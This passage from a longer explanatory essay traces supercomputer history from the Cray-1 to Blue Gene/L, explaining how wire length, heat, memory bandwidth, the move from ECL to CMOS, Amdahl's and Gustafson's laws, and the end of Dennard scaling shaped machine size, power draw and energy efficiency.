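A designer who wanted a faster clock therefore had to pack the circuits closer together. Halving the maximum distance between circuits cuts the volume they can occupy to an eighth. Spreading a vector computer across a large hall, as IBM had spread the AN/FSQ-7, would have made its clock far too slow.

Dense packing made heat the next problem. The Cray-1 used emitter-coupled logic (ECL), which is fast because its transistors never switch fully on or off. Each circuit sends a steady current down one of two paths to represent a one or a zero. Like a vacuum tube with its heater on, the circuit uses power even when idle. The Cray-1 had 24 racks with room for 72 circuit boards each. If the boards drew equal shares of 114 kilowatts, each gave off about 66 watts, a little more than a common light bulb.

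Air could not carry that much heat away from such a small space. Cray had already met this problem in the 6600, where a compressor in each of the machine's four arms pumped Freon, a refrigerant, through metal plates next to the circuits. The Cray-1 also used Freon. For the Cray-2 of 1985, Cray immersed the circuits in Fluorinert, a liquid that does not conduct electricity. ETA, a Control Data subsidiary, cooled the CMOS chips in its ETA10 with liquid nitrogen, which doubled the clock speed. Control Data closed ETA in 1989.

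These methods let a machine of a given size remove more heat, but the clock still limited how large a machine could be. Power could grow only as fast as engineers improved the cooling or found ways to use more circuits without longer wires.

### The limits of one shared memory

In Cray's designs, all processors used the same memory. This made programming easier, because every part of a program could find its data in one place. But the memory had to supply all the processors at once, so adding processors was only a partial way around the limit on a single processor's size.

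In Bell's calculation for the Cray-1, an operation such as an addition takes two numbers from memory and puts one back, so 80 million operations a second (80 megaflop/s) need 240 million memory accesses. A memory chip with a 50-nanosecond access time can handle only 20 million a second. The Cray-1 therefore divided its memory into 16 banks that could work in parallel, for a total of 320 million. That was a third more than 80 megaflop/s required, but the peak of 160 megaflop/s would have needed 480 million. The machine could reach its peak only because it had vector registers, small and very fast stores that kept lists of numbers next to the arithmetic units. These let a result go straight from one operation into the next without passing through memory.

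Without registers, the number of banks a machine needs is

banks = 3 × operations per second × memory access time

For the Cray-1 at 80 megaflop/s, this gives 3 × 80 million × 50 nanoseconds = 12 banks. A C90 at 16 gigaflop/s would need 2,400 with the same memory chips. Every processor must also have a path to every bank, so one processor and 16 banks need 16 paths, while 16 processors and 2,400 banks need 38,400. Faster memory chips, registers and shared paths reduced these numbers in real machines, but the number of connections still grew faster than the number of processors. More connections also meant more wire, which made a fast clock harder to achieve. If two processors needed the same bank at the same time, one had to wait.

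Designers did try machines with many simple processors. In ILLIAC IV, which began as a University of Illinois project, a single instruction controlled a whole array of processors with separate memories. Burroughs delivered only a quarter of the planned machine, in 1972, and NASA used it for specialised calculations until 1982. Such machines suffered from Amdahl's law, a rule about parallel computing that the computer designer Gene Amdahl set out in 1967. If a fraction s of a program has to run one step at a time, then N processors can speed it up by at most

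speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

With s at 10 percent, 64 processors make the program less than nine times as fast, and no number of processors can make it more than ten times as fast. Control Data's vector computer, the STAR, had a related weakness. It was quick with long lists of numbers but slower than the old 6600 and 7600 with single numbers, which limited its speed on whole programs. The Cray-1 beat the 7600 at both kinds of work. Most programs of the 1970s and 1980s gained more from one or a few very fast processors than from hundreds of slower ones, so customers had little reason to buy a machine that filled a building.

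### SAGE or ENIAC as the baseline

A SAGE site drew about 3 megawatts in 1958, some 26 times as much as the Cray-1's power supplies delivered in 1976. Most of that difference comes from counting the whole site, since a single AN/FSQ-7 computer drew half a megawatt, only about four times as much as a Cray-1. Bell's table has no machine above 3 megawatts until the Earth Simulator in 2002. Judging by the documented figures, leading scientific computers drew less power than a SAGE site for about four decades.

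Measured from ENIAC, the fall in power is small. ENIAC drew about 130 kilowatts without its fans, Stretch drew 100, and the Cray-1 drew about 114. Over the three decades from ENIAC to the Cray-1, speed rose 32,000-fold, from 5,000 additions a second to a peak of 160 million operations a second.

ENIAC is a fairer baseline than SAGE for the power of scientific machines because it did the same kind of work. ENIAC was built to finish calculations, as the Cray-1 was, and its customers could usually wait for repairs. SAGE had to serve a building full of operators day and night and keep running if a whole computer failed. With ENIAC as the baseline, the power record from 1945 to 1976 is flat. SAGE's military purpose is a weak reason to prefer ENIAC, because the Army paid for ENIAC and the first customers for Stretch, the 6600 and the Cray-1 were weapons laboratories.

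In 1958 the US government could supply a SAGE site with 3 megawatts and was willing to pay for it, so a shortage of electricity can't explain why scientific machines stayed near 100 kilowatts. The same supply could have run about 26 Cray-1s, leaving aside their cooling, but they would not have worked as a single computer 26 times as fast. Programmers would have had to divide each problem among machines with separate memories. Bell says that learning to do this took more than a decade and required new algorithms and completely new software.

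## 1983 to 2004: commodity microprocessors displace vector machines

Programmers began this work in the early 1980s on machines built from microprocessors, each a complete processor on a single chip. A microprocessor was much slower than a Cray, but it was cheap because manufacturers mass-produced the same chip for desktop computers. In 1993 a machine with 1,024 microprocessors topped the first TOP500 list, and by November 1998 microprocessor machines held all top ten places.

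### Why CMOS replaced ECL

A CMOS circuit has one group of transistors that connects its output to the power supply and another that connects it to ground. When one group conducts, the other is off, so current can't flow straight through and an idle circuit draws almost none. The circuit uses energy mainly when its output changes and it has to charge or discharge the wire to the next circuit. The Cray-1's ECL circuits, by contrast, drew a steady current even when idle.

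A processor from Digital Equipment Corporation shows how much power that steady current could use. *A 300MHz 115W 32b Bipolar ECL Microprocessor* (Jouppi, Boyle and colleagues, 1993) describes a single ECL chip with 468,000 transistors that drew up to 115 watts, though it had no circuits for floating-point arithmetic. About half of that power went to two caches, small fast memories that together held only 4 kilobytes. A processor reads a few bytes of a cache at a time, so most of these circuits were idle at any moment but still drew current.

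Heat also limited how many circuits an ECL chip could hold. Makers of ECL computers usually mounted many chips together on a module, which could typically remove less than 30 watts from each. An IBM mainframe chip of around 1990 held about 85,000 transistors, while Intel's 486, a CMOS microprocessor of the same period, held over a million, enough for a complete processor. Cray had spent his career packing circuit boards closer together to shorten the wires. Putting the whole processor on a chip one or two centimetres across made most of the wires short.

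ECL and related circuits stayed faster for longer than these figures might suggest. IBM, Fujitsu and Hitachi all released water-cooled ECL mainframes in 1990, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Shift of mainframe CPUs to CMOS*. IBM and Fujitsu switched to CMOS for their 1995 models, while Hitachi combined bipolar and CMOS circuits on the same chip. Hitachi's machine was three to four times as fast as theirs and gave better value for money. IBM's CMOS mainframes caught up in 1999. To close that gap in four years, they would have had to get 32 to 41 percent faster each year, even if Hitachi's design hadn't improved.

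Clock speeds show the same pattern over a longer period. By Bell's figures, microprocessor clock speeds rose from 5 megahertz in 1983 to 5 gigahertz in 2013, an increase of about 26 percent a year. Clock speeds in Cray's line of machines had risen by about 13 percent a year.

The other advantage of microprocessors was their larger market. Designing a processor costs about the same however many copies the company sells, so a microprocessor company could spread its design costs over far more processors than a maker of vector computers could. Strohmaier, Dongarra and colleagues (1999), in *The marketplace of high-performance computing*, cite a count of only 530 vector computers installed worldwide in 1992, and several manufacturers shared that market.

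The difference in price was largest for ordinary business computing. *Teardown of a logic chip from a vintage IBM ES/9000 mainframe* (2021) compares a $1.5 million IBM mainframe with a $10,000 computer built around the 486. The mainframe was about twice as fast, so the small computer gave about 75 times the performance per dollar. This comparison leaves out the mainframe's much faster input and output.

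In scientific computing the gap was smaller. Bell estimates that matching one vector processor typically took 8 to 10 scalar microprocessors, which work on one number at a time. Tech Monitor reported that Intel's iPSC/860 of 1990 had up to 128 microprocessors, a peak of 7.6 gigaflop/s and a price of about $3.5 million. That is about $27,000 per processor, so 8 to 10 cost $220,000 to $270,000. The largest Cray T90 cost $39 million in 1995, or $1.2 million for each of its 32 vector processors.

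However, those processors were faster than the ones Bell's ratio describes. Matching the peak speed of one T90 processor would have taken 34 Intel processors, costing about $920,000. Intel's hardware was therefore only about a quarter cheaper for the same peak speed, but it was five years older. Strohmaier and colleagues blame the T90's commercial failure on the poor price-performance of ECL.

### The Cosmic Cube and the nCUBE

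In 1983 a group at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) built the Cosmic Cube by connecting 64 small computers, each with an Intel microprocessor and its own memory. Programmers had to divide each problem among these computers, or nodes, which exchanged results by sending messages. According to Bell's timeline, the machine delivered 50 times the Cray-1's performance per dollar, but he doesn't explain how this was measured.

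The nodes formed a hypercube, in which each node is numbered in binary and linked directly to every node whose number differs from its own in one digit. With 64 nodes, each needs six links, and a message crosses at most six. Doubling the number of nodes adds only one link to each. A hypercube of 1,024 nodes needs 5,120 links, far fewer than the 38,400 memory paths in the earlier estimate for 16 Cray processors.

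Many people doubted that so many processors could work efficiently on one problem. Under Amdahl's law, a program that spends 1 percent of its time on serial work, which must run one step at a time, can never run more than 100 times as fast, however many processors it uses. People often assumed that real scientific programs spent several percent of their time on serial work. In 1985 the computer scientist Alan Karp offered $100 to the first person to run real scientific programs at least 200 times as fast on a parallel computer as on a single processor. He left the offer open for ten years, and Bell later added an annual prize of $1,000.

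John Gustafson, Gary Montry and Robert Benner of Sandia, another American weapons laboratory, won both in early 1988 with a 1,024-processor nCUBE. Their three programs simulated a bending beam, waves passing a set of barriers, and an unstable fluid. Dongarra, Karp and Kennedy, in *The Gordon Bell Awards for 1987*, report speed-ups of 400 to over 600. As judges, they had expected the winner to reach 50 or less. The Los Angeles Times (1988) put the previously accepted limit at 50 to 100.

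The serial share of real programs could therefore be much smaller than the sceptics assumed. In the best of the three results, a program ran 637 times as fast on 1,024 processors as on one, which is possible only if its serial share is at most about 0.06 percent.

Some of the remaining loss came from using a small problem, which had to fit in one processor's half megabyte of memory so that the team could measure the speed-up. *Development of Parallel Methods For a 1024-Processor Hypercube* (Gustafson, Montry and Benner, 1988) gives an example with about 50,000 variables, or about 50 for each of the 1,024 processors. In every step of the simulation, each processor spends 6 milliseconds on arithmetic and another 4 milliseconds exchanging data with its neighbours, so communication takes 40 percent of the time.

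### Gustafson's answer to Amdahl

Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, argued that scientists don't use larger computers to run the same small problems. They decide how long they are willing to wait and then add detail until the computer needs that long. He therefore kept the running time fixed and let the problem grow with the number of processors N. If s′ is the serial share of the running time on the parallel computer, a single processor would need s′ + (1 − s′)N times as long for the same work. This gives

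scaled speed-up = N − (N − 1)s′

For 1,024 processors and a serial share of 1 percent, the scaled speedup is 1,024 − 1,023 × 0.01, or about 1,014. Amdahl's formula, which assumes a fixed problem size, gives 1/(0.01 + 0.99/1,024), or about 91.

The formulas don't contradict each other, because they apply the 1 percent to different running times. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* points out that Amdahl's serial share is a share of the time on a single processor. If Gustafson's enlarged problem takes one hour on the parallel computer, it would take 1,014 hours on a single processor. The serial work takes 1 percent of one hour, which is about 0.001 percent of the single-processor time. With this smaller share, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 1,014. Sandia had shown that the serial share can shrink when the problem grows, but according to *Speeding Up Parallel Processing*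 (1988), newspapers and even the journal *Science* suggested that Sandia had disproved Amdahl's law.

The measurements are consistent with this. The beam program took 1,614 seconds on one processor with 2,048 elements, and 1,619 seconds on 1,024 processors with 1,024 times as many elements (about 2 million).

If scientists respond to a faster computer by adding detail to their simulations, a more efficient chip gives them little reason to buy a smaller machine. But some programs don't divide as well among processors. In the same competition, a circuit simulation ran only 39 times as fast on 127 processors as on one. The nCUBE was also slow for its time. Its 1,024 processors together sustained 70 to 130 megaflop/s, while another entrant's ocean model ran at 450 megaflop/s on the four processors of a Cray X-MP.

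### "The attack of the killer micros"

Eugene Brooks of the Livermore laboratory expected microprocessors to close that gap soon. In October 1989, he wrote on Usenet, in capitals, "Nothing will withstand the attack of the killer micros!" He said the best microprocessors were already faster than supercomputers on scalar programs. He predicted that future supercomputers would contain hundreds to thousands of mass-market microprocessors, and that only the network and some of the disk electronics would need special designs.

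McCalpin (1989), in *ATTACK OF KILLER MICROS*, replied as a user of vector machines. Some of his programs ran over 100 times as fast on an ETA10 as on a good microprocessor workstation, and 20 times as fast as on a new desktop machine with vector hardware. But he had to share the ETA10. For those programs, the desktop machine running all day could do as much work as the ETA10 did in 1.2 hours, so anyone who got less than 1.2 hours a day on the ETA10 was better off with the desktop machine.

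McCalpin also doubted that mass-market chips would ever have fast enough access to memory. A vector processor that adds two lists has to move 24 bytes in every clock cycle, because it fetches two 8-byte numbers and stores a third. Ordinary programs don't need nearly that much bandwidth, so a chip company would lose money by providing it. This was a good objection, and the same problem came up again when laboratories compared clusters with the Earth Simulator.

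Brooks thought cost mattered more, and in *Killer Micros and vectorized code* (1990) made fun of the objection that a one-hour job on a Cray Y-MP processor might take five hours on a microprocessor. Another participant in the 1989 discussion had already pointed out that few people got a Cray processor to themselves. Cray Research saw the danger too. Brooks reported in *Evans and Sutherland quits the superbusiness* that its chief executive had called the progress of microprocessors "astounding" in a conference speech.

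### The CM-5, MPI and Beowulf

The prediction seemed to come true in June 1993, when CM-5s took the first four places on the first TOP500 list. The fastest was more than four times as fast as a 16-processor Cray C90. But each of the CM-5's microprocessors had four vector coprocessors to speed up arithmetic, so the machine was not built purely from mass-market parts. Strohmaier and colleagues say this design was too complex for both Thinking Machines and its customers. The company stopped making hardware in 1994.

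Japanese machines with vector processors then held first place for most of the next three and a half years. Fujitsu's Numerical Wind Tunnel, built for aerospace research, reached 124 gigaflop/s in 1993 with only 140 processors. Unlike a Cray, it was a network of nodes with separate memories, and Fujitsu soon sold a commercial version made in CMOS. The last conventional vector machine in the top ten, with one memory shared by all its processors, was an NEC SX-4 in June 1996. Vector processors could therefore still compete for first place after ECL and the single shared memory were no longer competitive.

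A software standard made it easier for other buyers to follow. In the early 1990s each manufacturer had its own way of passing messages between nodes, so a program written for one machine might need extensive changes to run on another. The Message Passing Interface (MPI), published in 1994, gave programmers a common set of commands. In a weather model, each node might hold one patch of the map. At every time step it sends the values along the patch's edges to the neighbouring nodes, waits for theirs and calculates its own patch. Because the commands are the same everywhere, a laboratory can move the program to a larger machine or one from another company.

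In 1994, Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker built the first Beowulf cluster at NASA (*HPC evolves from the commodity cluster*, Scientific Computing World). They connected ordinary personal computers with a standard office network and used free software. These clusters were much slower than the fastest machines of their day, but a university department could afford one, and its students learned to write the kind of program the largest machines needed.

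### Why machines could now keep growing

Most importantly, wire length and shared memory no longer limited the size of the machine. In a Cray, signals had to cross the machine within one or a few clock cycles. In a cluster, only the circuits inside a node have to keep to that node's clock, and messages between nodes can take much longer, as long as programs don't send too many.

On the nCUBE, starting a message took about 350 microseconds. With signals travelling at 20 centimetres per nanosecond, an extra 10 metres of cable would add 50 nanoseconds, or about one seven-thousandth of that delay. Later networks were much faster, but putting a cabinet on the far side of the room still made little difference to the delay.

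Every new node also added its own memory, so processors no longer had to compete for the same memory banks. A hypercube still needed more links per node as it grew, which limited Intel's hypercubes to 128 processors. In 1992 Intel switched to a flat grid, in which each node links only to its four neighbours regardless of the machine's size. Its next machine could have up to 2,048 processors.

After that, a buyer with enough money, electricity and floor space could order more cabinets. Programs still had to divide their work among the processors, but if no single program could use all of a large machine, the buyer could run several at once. Bell gives the example of a program that can't use more than 10,000 processors. A machine with 100,000 can run ten such jobs at once. Ten smaller machines could do the same work, but the large one could also run a single very large problem if someone wrote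 a program for it.

### ASCI Red and ASCI White

Among buyers, the US Department of Energy took the most advantage of this. It had stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992 and needed simulations to check that the old ones still worked. Japanese companies were building the fastest computers, and no American company seemed ready to replace Cray. The department's Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI), which started in 1994, paid for new machines and the software to run on them.

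Intel built the first machine, ASCI Red, for Sandia. In June 1997, with 7,264 processors, it became the first computer to exceed one teraflop/s on Linpack. An upgrade to 9,632 processors raised its speed to 2.4 teraflop/s. It filled 74 cabinets on 1,600 square feet (150 square metres) and drew 850 kilowatts, or about 11.5 kilowatts per cabinet. A Cray-1, which had a single processor, drew ten times as much power as one of these cabinets.

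By 1999 ASCI Red ran Linpack at 15,000 times the peak speed of the Cray-1 and drew 850 kilowatts, about 7.5 times as much power. Speed per watt had therefore improved about 2,000 times in 23 years. At ASCI Red's efficiency, a computer as fast as the Cray-1 would have needed only about 57 watts. Sandia bought a machine that drew more power than the Cray-1 because it wanted to simulate nuclear weapons in much more detail than a Cray-1 could.

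IBM's ASCI White, at Livermore, took first place in November 2000 with 8,192 processors and a Linpack speed of 4.9 teraflop/s. That was only 40 percent of its peak speed, compared with 75 percent for the upgraded ASCI Red. By 2001 White's result had risen to about 7.2 teraflop/s, or 59 percent of its peak. IBM built White from its SP line, which it also sold to businesses as database servers, so business customers helped pay for the design.

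### The Earth Simulator

In June 2002 the Earth Simulator, built by NEC, was about five times as fast as ASCI White. It used fewer processors, each a vector processor with a peak speed of 8 gigaflop/s. Bell says the result caused concern in the United States, although Japan had made its plans public before 2000.

| Machine | Year of result | Processors | Linpack speed (gigaflop/s) | Share of peak (%) | Gigaflop/s per processor |
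|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CM-5 | 1993 | 1,024 | 60 | 46 | 0.06 |
| Numerical Wind Tunnel | 1993 | 140 (vector) | 124 | 53 | 0.89 |
| ASCI Red, upgraded | 1999 | 9,632 | 2,400 | 75 | 0.25 |
| ASCI White, improved result | 2001 | 8,192 | 7,200 | 59 | 0.88 |
| Earth Simulator | 2002 | 5,120 (vector) | 35,860 | 88 | 7.0 |

Each of the Earth Simulator's processors did the work of about 8 of ASCI White's, which fits Bell's estimate of 8 to 10. By Bell's power figures, the Earth Simulator was also four times as energy-efficient as ASCI Red had been three years earlier. It had the two features that allowed microprocessor machines to grow. Its vector processors used CMOS, which NEC had adopted in place of ECL in the mid-1990s, and a network connected its nodes.

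Defenders of vector machines argued that clusters of mass-market processors performed worse in practice than their ratings suggested. Linpack does many calculations with each number it fetches from memory, which suits almost any machine. Climate and ocean models do far fewer, so processors often wait for data, and clusters reached only a small fraction of their peak speed on such programs. McCalpin had predicted this weakness in 1989. Strohmaier and colleagues confirm that Intel's i860, the chip in the iPSC/860, fell far short of its advertised peak, and they credit Cray's memory design for the high efficiency of its machines. The ocean model in the 1987 competition had run at about half of the X-MP's peak.

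This argument is sound, but a laboratory's choice of machine also depends on price. If a vector machine sustains four times the share of its peak speed that a cluster does, the cluster is still the better purchase when it costs less than a quarter as much per unit of peak speed. Laboratories whose programs depended heavily on memory had the best reason to pay for vector processors. Others could buy a cluster and accept that much of its peak speed would go unused.

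Buyers didn't always use their new freedom to add more processors. The Earth Simulator, the leading machine in 2002, had fewer than ASCI Red, the leader in 1999. It still drew almost four times as much power, because each of its vector processors, with its share of memory and network, drew about 625 watts, compared with 88 in ASCI Red. Kogge and Resnick (2014), in *Yearly Update*, found that the average speed of the top ten machines grew by a factor of about 1.8 a year. Before 2004 the number of processors per machine grew slowly, while clock speeds rose quickly. In late 2004 IBM's Blue Gene/L took first place with 32,768 processors.

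## 2004 to 2012: the end of Dennard scaling and the power wall

By November 2005 Blue Gene/L had grown to 131,072 processors, more than 13 times as many as ASCI Red, but each ran at only 700 megahertz. The Intel chips in the machine that ranked fifth in June 2004 ran more than four times as fast. Until around 2004, each generation of smaller transistors had let chip makers raise clock speeds without making the chips too hot to use. Once this stopped working, very large numbers of slow processors became an attractive way to build a leading machine.

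### How shrinking held down the power

The power that a CMOS circuit uses for switching is

P = a × C × V² × f

where C is the capacitance of the wires and transistor gates that it charges and discharges, V the supply voltage, f the clock frequency and a the fraction of cycles in which the circuit switches.

The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reprints the 1974 paper in which Robert Dennard and five colleagues worked out how to shrink a transistor. Suppose all its dimensions shrink by a factor k. The capacitance of a gate depends on its area divided by the thickness of the insulator beneath it. The area falls by k² and the thickness by k, so the capacitance falls by k. Designers also lower the voltage by k, to keep the electric field across the thinner insulator the same. The smaller transistor switches faster, so the clock can speed up by k. The power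 per transistor becomes

a × (C/k) × (V/k)² × (k × f) = P/k²

Since k² times as many transistors now fit into the same area, the power per unit of area doesn't change.

A typical generation had a k of 1.4. Twice as many transistors fitted on a chip, each drew about half the power, and the clock ran 40 percent faster, for the same total power. The energy for one switching operation fell by a factor of k³, or 2.7. At one generation every two years, efficiency would double about every 1.4 years. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) points out that the number of transistors on a chip could not have kept doubling for decades without these rules, because the chips would eventually have melted.

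Real chips followed the scaling rules only loosely. Kogge and Resnick's data show power per unit of area rising about a thousandfold between 1975 and 2005, although they describe it as roughly constant in these years. Voltages fell only to about a quarter of their earlier level, while transistors' dimensions shrank much more, and a typical processor's power rose from about one watt to over a hundred. Cheap air cooling could handle about 100 watts per chip, so the industry had used up most of its cooling margin by the time voltages stopped falling.

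### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor starts to conduct when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. If designers lower the supply voltage, they have to lower the threshold too, or the transistor switches slowly. But a small leakage current flows even below the threshold, and it grows roughly tenfold for every 90 millivolts by which the threshold is lowered. Another generation with k = 1.4 would lower a threshold of 0.40 volts to 0.29 and increase the leakage nearly 20 times. This current flows whether or not the circuit is working, so CMOS would gradually lose the low idle power that had helped it replace ECL.

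Designers therefore kept the threshold voltage nearly constant, and the supply voltage stayed near 1 volt. The table shows the effect of one more generation with k = 1.4, as multiples of the previous generation's values.

| | Voltage falls, clock rises (Dennard) | Voltage fixed, clock rises | Voltage and clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Voltage | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
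| Clock frequency | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 0.51 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Transistors per unit of area | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Switching operations per joule | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

If the voltage is fixed and the clock speed rises, the heat from each square centimetre doubles in one generation. Even if the clock speed is also fixed, a chip with all its transistors active gives off 40 percent more heat than the one before. Efficiency still improves, but only by a factor of 1.4 per generation, so it takes about four years to double.

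Clock speeds stalled near 3 gigahertz. As late as 2006, the semiconductor industry's official roadmap projected 20 gigahertz by 2012. Kogge and Resnick think the roadmap was right about how fast transistors could switch, but chips running at that speed would have overheated. They call power the main cause of the change around 2004, though other limits arrived at almost the same time. For example, extra transistors no longer made a single processor much faster, and fast connections between chips were becoming complex and used a lot of power. Chip makers began using the extra transistors to put several processors, now called cores, on one chip.

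Clock speeds in the ten fastest computers rose by about 40 percent a year from 1992 to 2003. After 2004 they hardly rose, and the number of cores grew by about 67 percent a year instead. Kogge and Resnick fitted trends to these machines in which speed was multiplied by 1.88 each year and energy per operation by 0.62. Together, these trends imply that power grew by about 17 percent a year, close to the 18 percent in their separate fit to the power data. The actual rise was less even, as the highest power among these machines was usually 1 to 3 megawatts until 2008 and then climbed quickly to between 10 and 20 megawatts.

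### Green Destiny and the Green500

In 2002 Wu-chun Feng's group at Los Alamos built Green Destiny, the first cluster designed mainly to save power, from 240 low-power Transmeta processors. It took up 5 square feet (half a square metre) of floor. *Green Supercomputing Comes of Age* (Feng, Feng and Ge, 2008) reports that it drew as little as 3.2 kilowatts without disks, but uses 5 kilowatts to compare it with ASCI White, probably because that figure includes disks.

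Green Destiny reached 101 gigaflop/s on Linpack, or about 20 megaflop/s per watt, compared with less than 4 for ASCI White. But the Earth Simulator, which also started running in 2002, reached 11 megaflop/s per watt based on its power figure in the TOP500 list, so Green Destiny was less than twice as efficient as the fastest computer of its day.

Feng's group also cared about reliability. Green Destiny ran for two years in a dusty warehouse at 85°F (29°C), with no cooling and no unscheduled stop. ASCI White ran for about 5 hours between failures in 2001 and 40 hours in 2003, but it had 34 times as many processors as Green Destiny. At ASCI White's 2003 failure rate per processor, a machine with Green Destiny's 240 processors would run for about 57 days between failures. Green Destiny did far better, and Feng and colleagues credit its low temperature. They cite a rule that the failure rate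 doubles with every 10°C rise in temperature. Their evidence for the rule is thin. It includes a single 128-node cluster that failed once a week in winter and twice a week in warmer weather.

Many supercomputer specialists ridiculed Green Destiny because they thought it gave up too much speed. Matching the Earth Simulator would have taken about 355 copies of it, with 85,000 processors and a power draw of about 1.8 megawatts, not counting the network to connect them.

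Feng and colleagues date the start of the Green500 to November 2006, when its website opened. In *Green HPC* (2024), Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues say the ranking began in 2009 with three exploratory lists. The TOP500 website has published it since 2013. Benhari and colleagues add that small experimental machines have no chance of appearing on it, which would rule out a machine like Green Destiny.

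### Blue Gene/L

IBM used low-power processors to build Blue Gene/L, the fastest computer in the world at the time. Its engineers started with the PowerPC 440, a processor for embedded systems, the small computers inside products such as printers and network equipment. They put two of these on each chip, along with stronger floating-point circuits, memory and the connections to the machine's networks. Each node needed only this chip and ordinary memory chips. *Overview of the Blue Gene/L system architecture* (Gara, Blumrich and colleagues) describes a design for 65,536 nodes with a peak speed of 360 teraflop/s.

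Alan Gara, the chief architect, explained the choice in a talk covered by the trade journal Microprocessor Report. A leading supercomputer is allowed a great deal of money and power, but with more than 131,000 processors, IBM still had to limit both. A simple embedded design also made the machine less complex and delays less likely. The chips gave off so little heat that a cabinet could hold 1,024 nodes. Kogge and Resnick put the usual limit with conventional processors at about a hundred.

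IBM could test the design on a small machine and then add cabinets. A prototype with 8,192 processors ranked fourth in June 2004. In June 2005 the Livermore machine had 65,536 processors, ran at 136.8 teraflop/s and drew 716 kilowatts, and by November IBM had doubled it to 131,072 processors and 280.6 teraflop/s (TOP500, 2005). The TOP500 list of November 2006 gives the doubled machine's power as 1,433 kilowatts. It was nearly eight times as fast as the Earth Simulator and used less than half the power.

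| Machine | Processors or cores | Linpack speed (teraflop/s) | Power (kW) | Watts per core | Gigaflop/s per core | Megaflop/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green Destiny | 240 | 0.101 | 5 | 21 | 0.4 | 20 |
| Earth Simulator | 5,120 | 35.9 | 3,200 | 625 | 7.0 | 11 |
| ASC Purple | 12,208 | 75.8 | 1,992 | 163 | 6.2 | 38 |
| Blue Gene/L | 131,072 | 280.6 | 1,433 | 11 | 2.1 | 196 |

ASC Purple is the best comparison for judging Blue Gene/L's design, because IBM built it for the same laboratory at about the same time, but with conventional server processors. Each ASC Purple core was 2.9 times as fast as a Blue Gene/L core and needed 15 times the power. The transistors in the two machines can't have differed enough to explain this fivefold gap in efficiency, so most of it must come from Blue Gene/L's use of simple, slow cores.

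Fast processors need more complicated circuits and often a higher voltage, which is squared in the power equation. Kogge and Resnick illustrate this with benchmarks of two later processor designs from the British company ARM. On average, doubling the speed tripled the energy needed for the same work.

Blue Gene/L's power figure is uncertain. The half-size machine, the full machine and a smaller Blue Gene at IBM's own laboratory all work out at 22.4 kilowatts per cabinet, so somebody probably multiplied a standard figure by the number of cabinets. Feng and colleagues give 28.14 kilowatts per cabinet, or 1.8 megawatts for all 64. At that power, Blue Gene/L would use a little over half as much as the Earth Simulator and still be 14 times as efficient.

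In 2008 Feng and colleagues warned that, without new technology, a one-petaflop/s machine would need 75 to 100 megawatts, including cooling. That might have been true at the Earth Simulator's efficiency, but at Blue Gene/L's the machine would have needed only about 5 megawatts before cooling. The article's rule of thumb, 0.7 megawatts of cooling for each megawatt of computing, brings the total to about 9.

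### Programs that could not use slow cores

Slow cores help only if a program can keep a very large number of them busy. IBM's *Blue Gene/L Supercomputer Overview* (2004) describes the machine as a computer for MPI programs and others like them. Amdahl's law shows how thoroughly these programs had to divide their work. Suppose a program of fixed size has a serial share s, measured on one processor. If a single Blue Gene/L core would need one unit of time for the whole program, the running times are

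Blue Gene/L: s + (1 − s)/131,072

ASC Purple: [s + (1 − s)/12,208] / 2.9

Blue Gene/L finishes before ASC Purple only if the serial share s is below about 0.003 percent, or one part in 32,000. The best of Sandia's prize-winning programs of 1988 had a serial share of at most 0.06 percent. At exactly 0.06 percent, it would run 2.6 times as fast on ASC Purple as on Blue Gene/L, although Blue Gene/L was nearly four times as fast on Linpack. This calculation ignores the time for messages, and Gustafson's reply to Amdahl still applies to scientists who can enlarge their problems. But some users have a fixed problem and want the answer sooner, and adding more slow cores helps them little.

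Blue Gene/L was also short of memory, with about half a gigabyte per node, so programmers had to cut their data into small pieces. The machine could use one processor in each node for calculation and the other for messages, which halved the peak speed.

Many programs did scale, however, including some very different from Linpack. The Graph500 benchmark measures how quickly a computer can trace the links in a huge network of points, which involves irregular memory use and a lot of communication. Kogge and Resnick found that doubling the number of nodes typically made a system 1.9 times as fast on this test. Later Blue Gene machines solved the largest problems, though some smaller specialised computers were about 30 times as fast per node.

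Feng and colleagues objected to the low-power approach on economic grounds, because machines like Blue Gene/L needed modified chips instead of cheap mass-market ones. They preferred to keep ordinary processors and have software lower the clock speed and voltage while a processor waits for data. In their tests, this saved an average of 20 percent of the processors' energy and made programs 3 percent slower. The method was cheap to adopt, but the saving was small compared with the fivefold difference between ASC Purple and Blue Gene/L.

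### How fast efficiency improved

Published estimates of efficiency growth seem to disagree, but they cover different years and different machines.

Kogge and Resnick fitted their line to the most efficient of the top ten machines up to 2014. Energy per operation fell by 38 percent a year, so efficiency doubled about every 1.45 years. Conventional machines fell behind this line after 2004. Blue Gene/L brought the best results back to it in a single jump, and from 2008 machines with accelerators, such as GPUs and IBM's Cell chip, did so again.

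Supercomputer efficiency doubled every 2.1 years from 2009 to 2019, both for the fastest machine and for the TOP500 as a whole, according to Koomey's *Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time*. He gives no rate for earlier years because he considers the older power data unreliable. Benhari and colleagues tracked the top machine on the Green500, where efficiency rose from 4.5 gigaflop/s per watt in late 2013 to 65.4 in 2023, doubling about every 2.6 years. In their 2025 paper, they found little further improvement on the latest lists.

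| Estimate | Machines | Years | Efficiency doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koomey, Berard and colleagues | computers of all kinds | 1946–2009 | 1.57 years |
| Kogge and Resnick | most efficient of the top ten | up to 2014 | 1.45 years |
| Koomey | fastest machine, and the whole TOP500 | 2009–2019 | 2.1 years |
| Benhari and colleagues | leader of the Green500 | 2013–2023 | 2.6 years |

Estimates that start later include fewer of the big design changes. Kogge and Resnick's trend line covers both Blue Gene/L and the arrival of accelerators. Koomey's period starts after Blue Gene/L, and the Green500 figures start when efficient machines already had accelerators. The later estimates therefore show slower rates partly because they leave out these changes, and partly because Dennard scaling ended.

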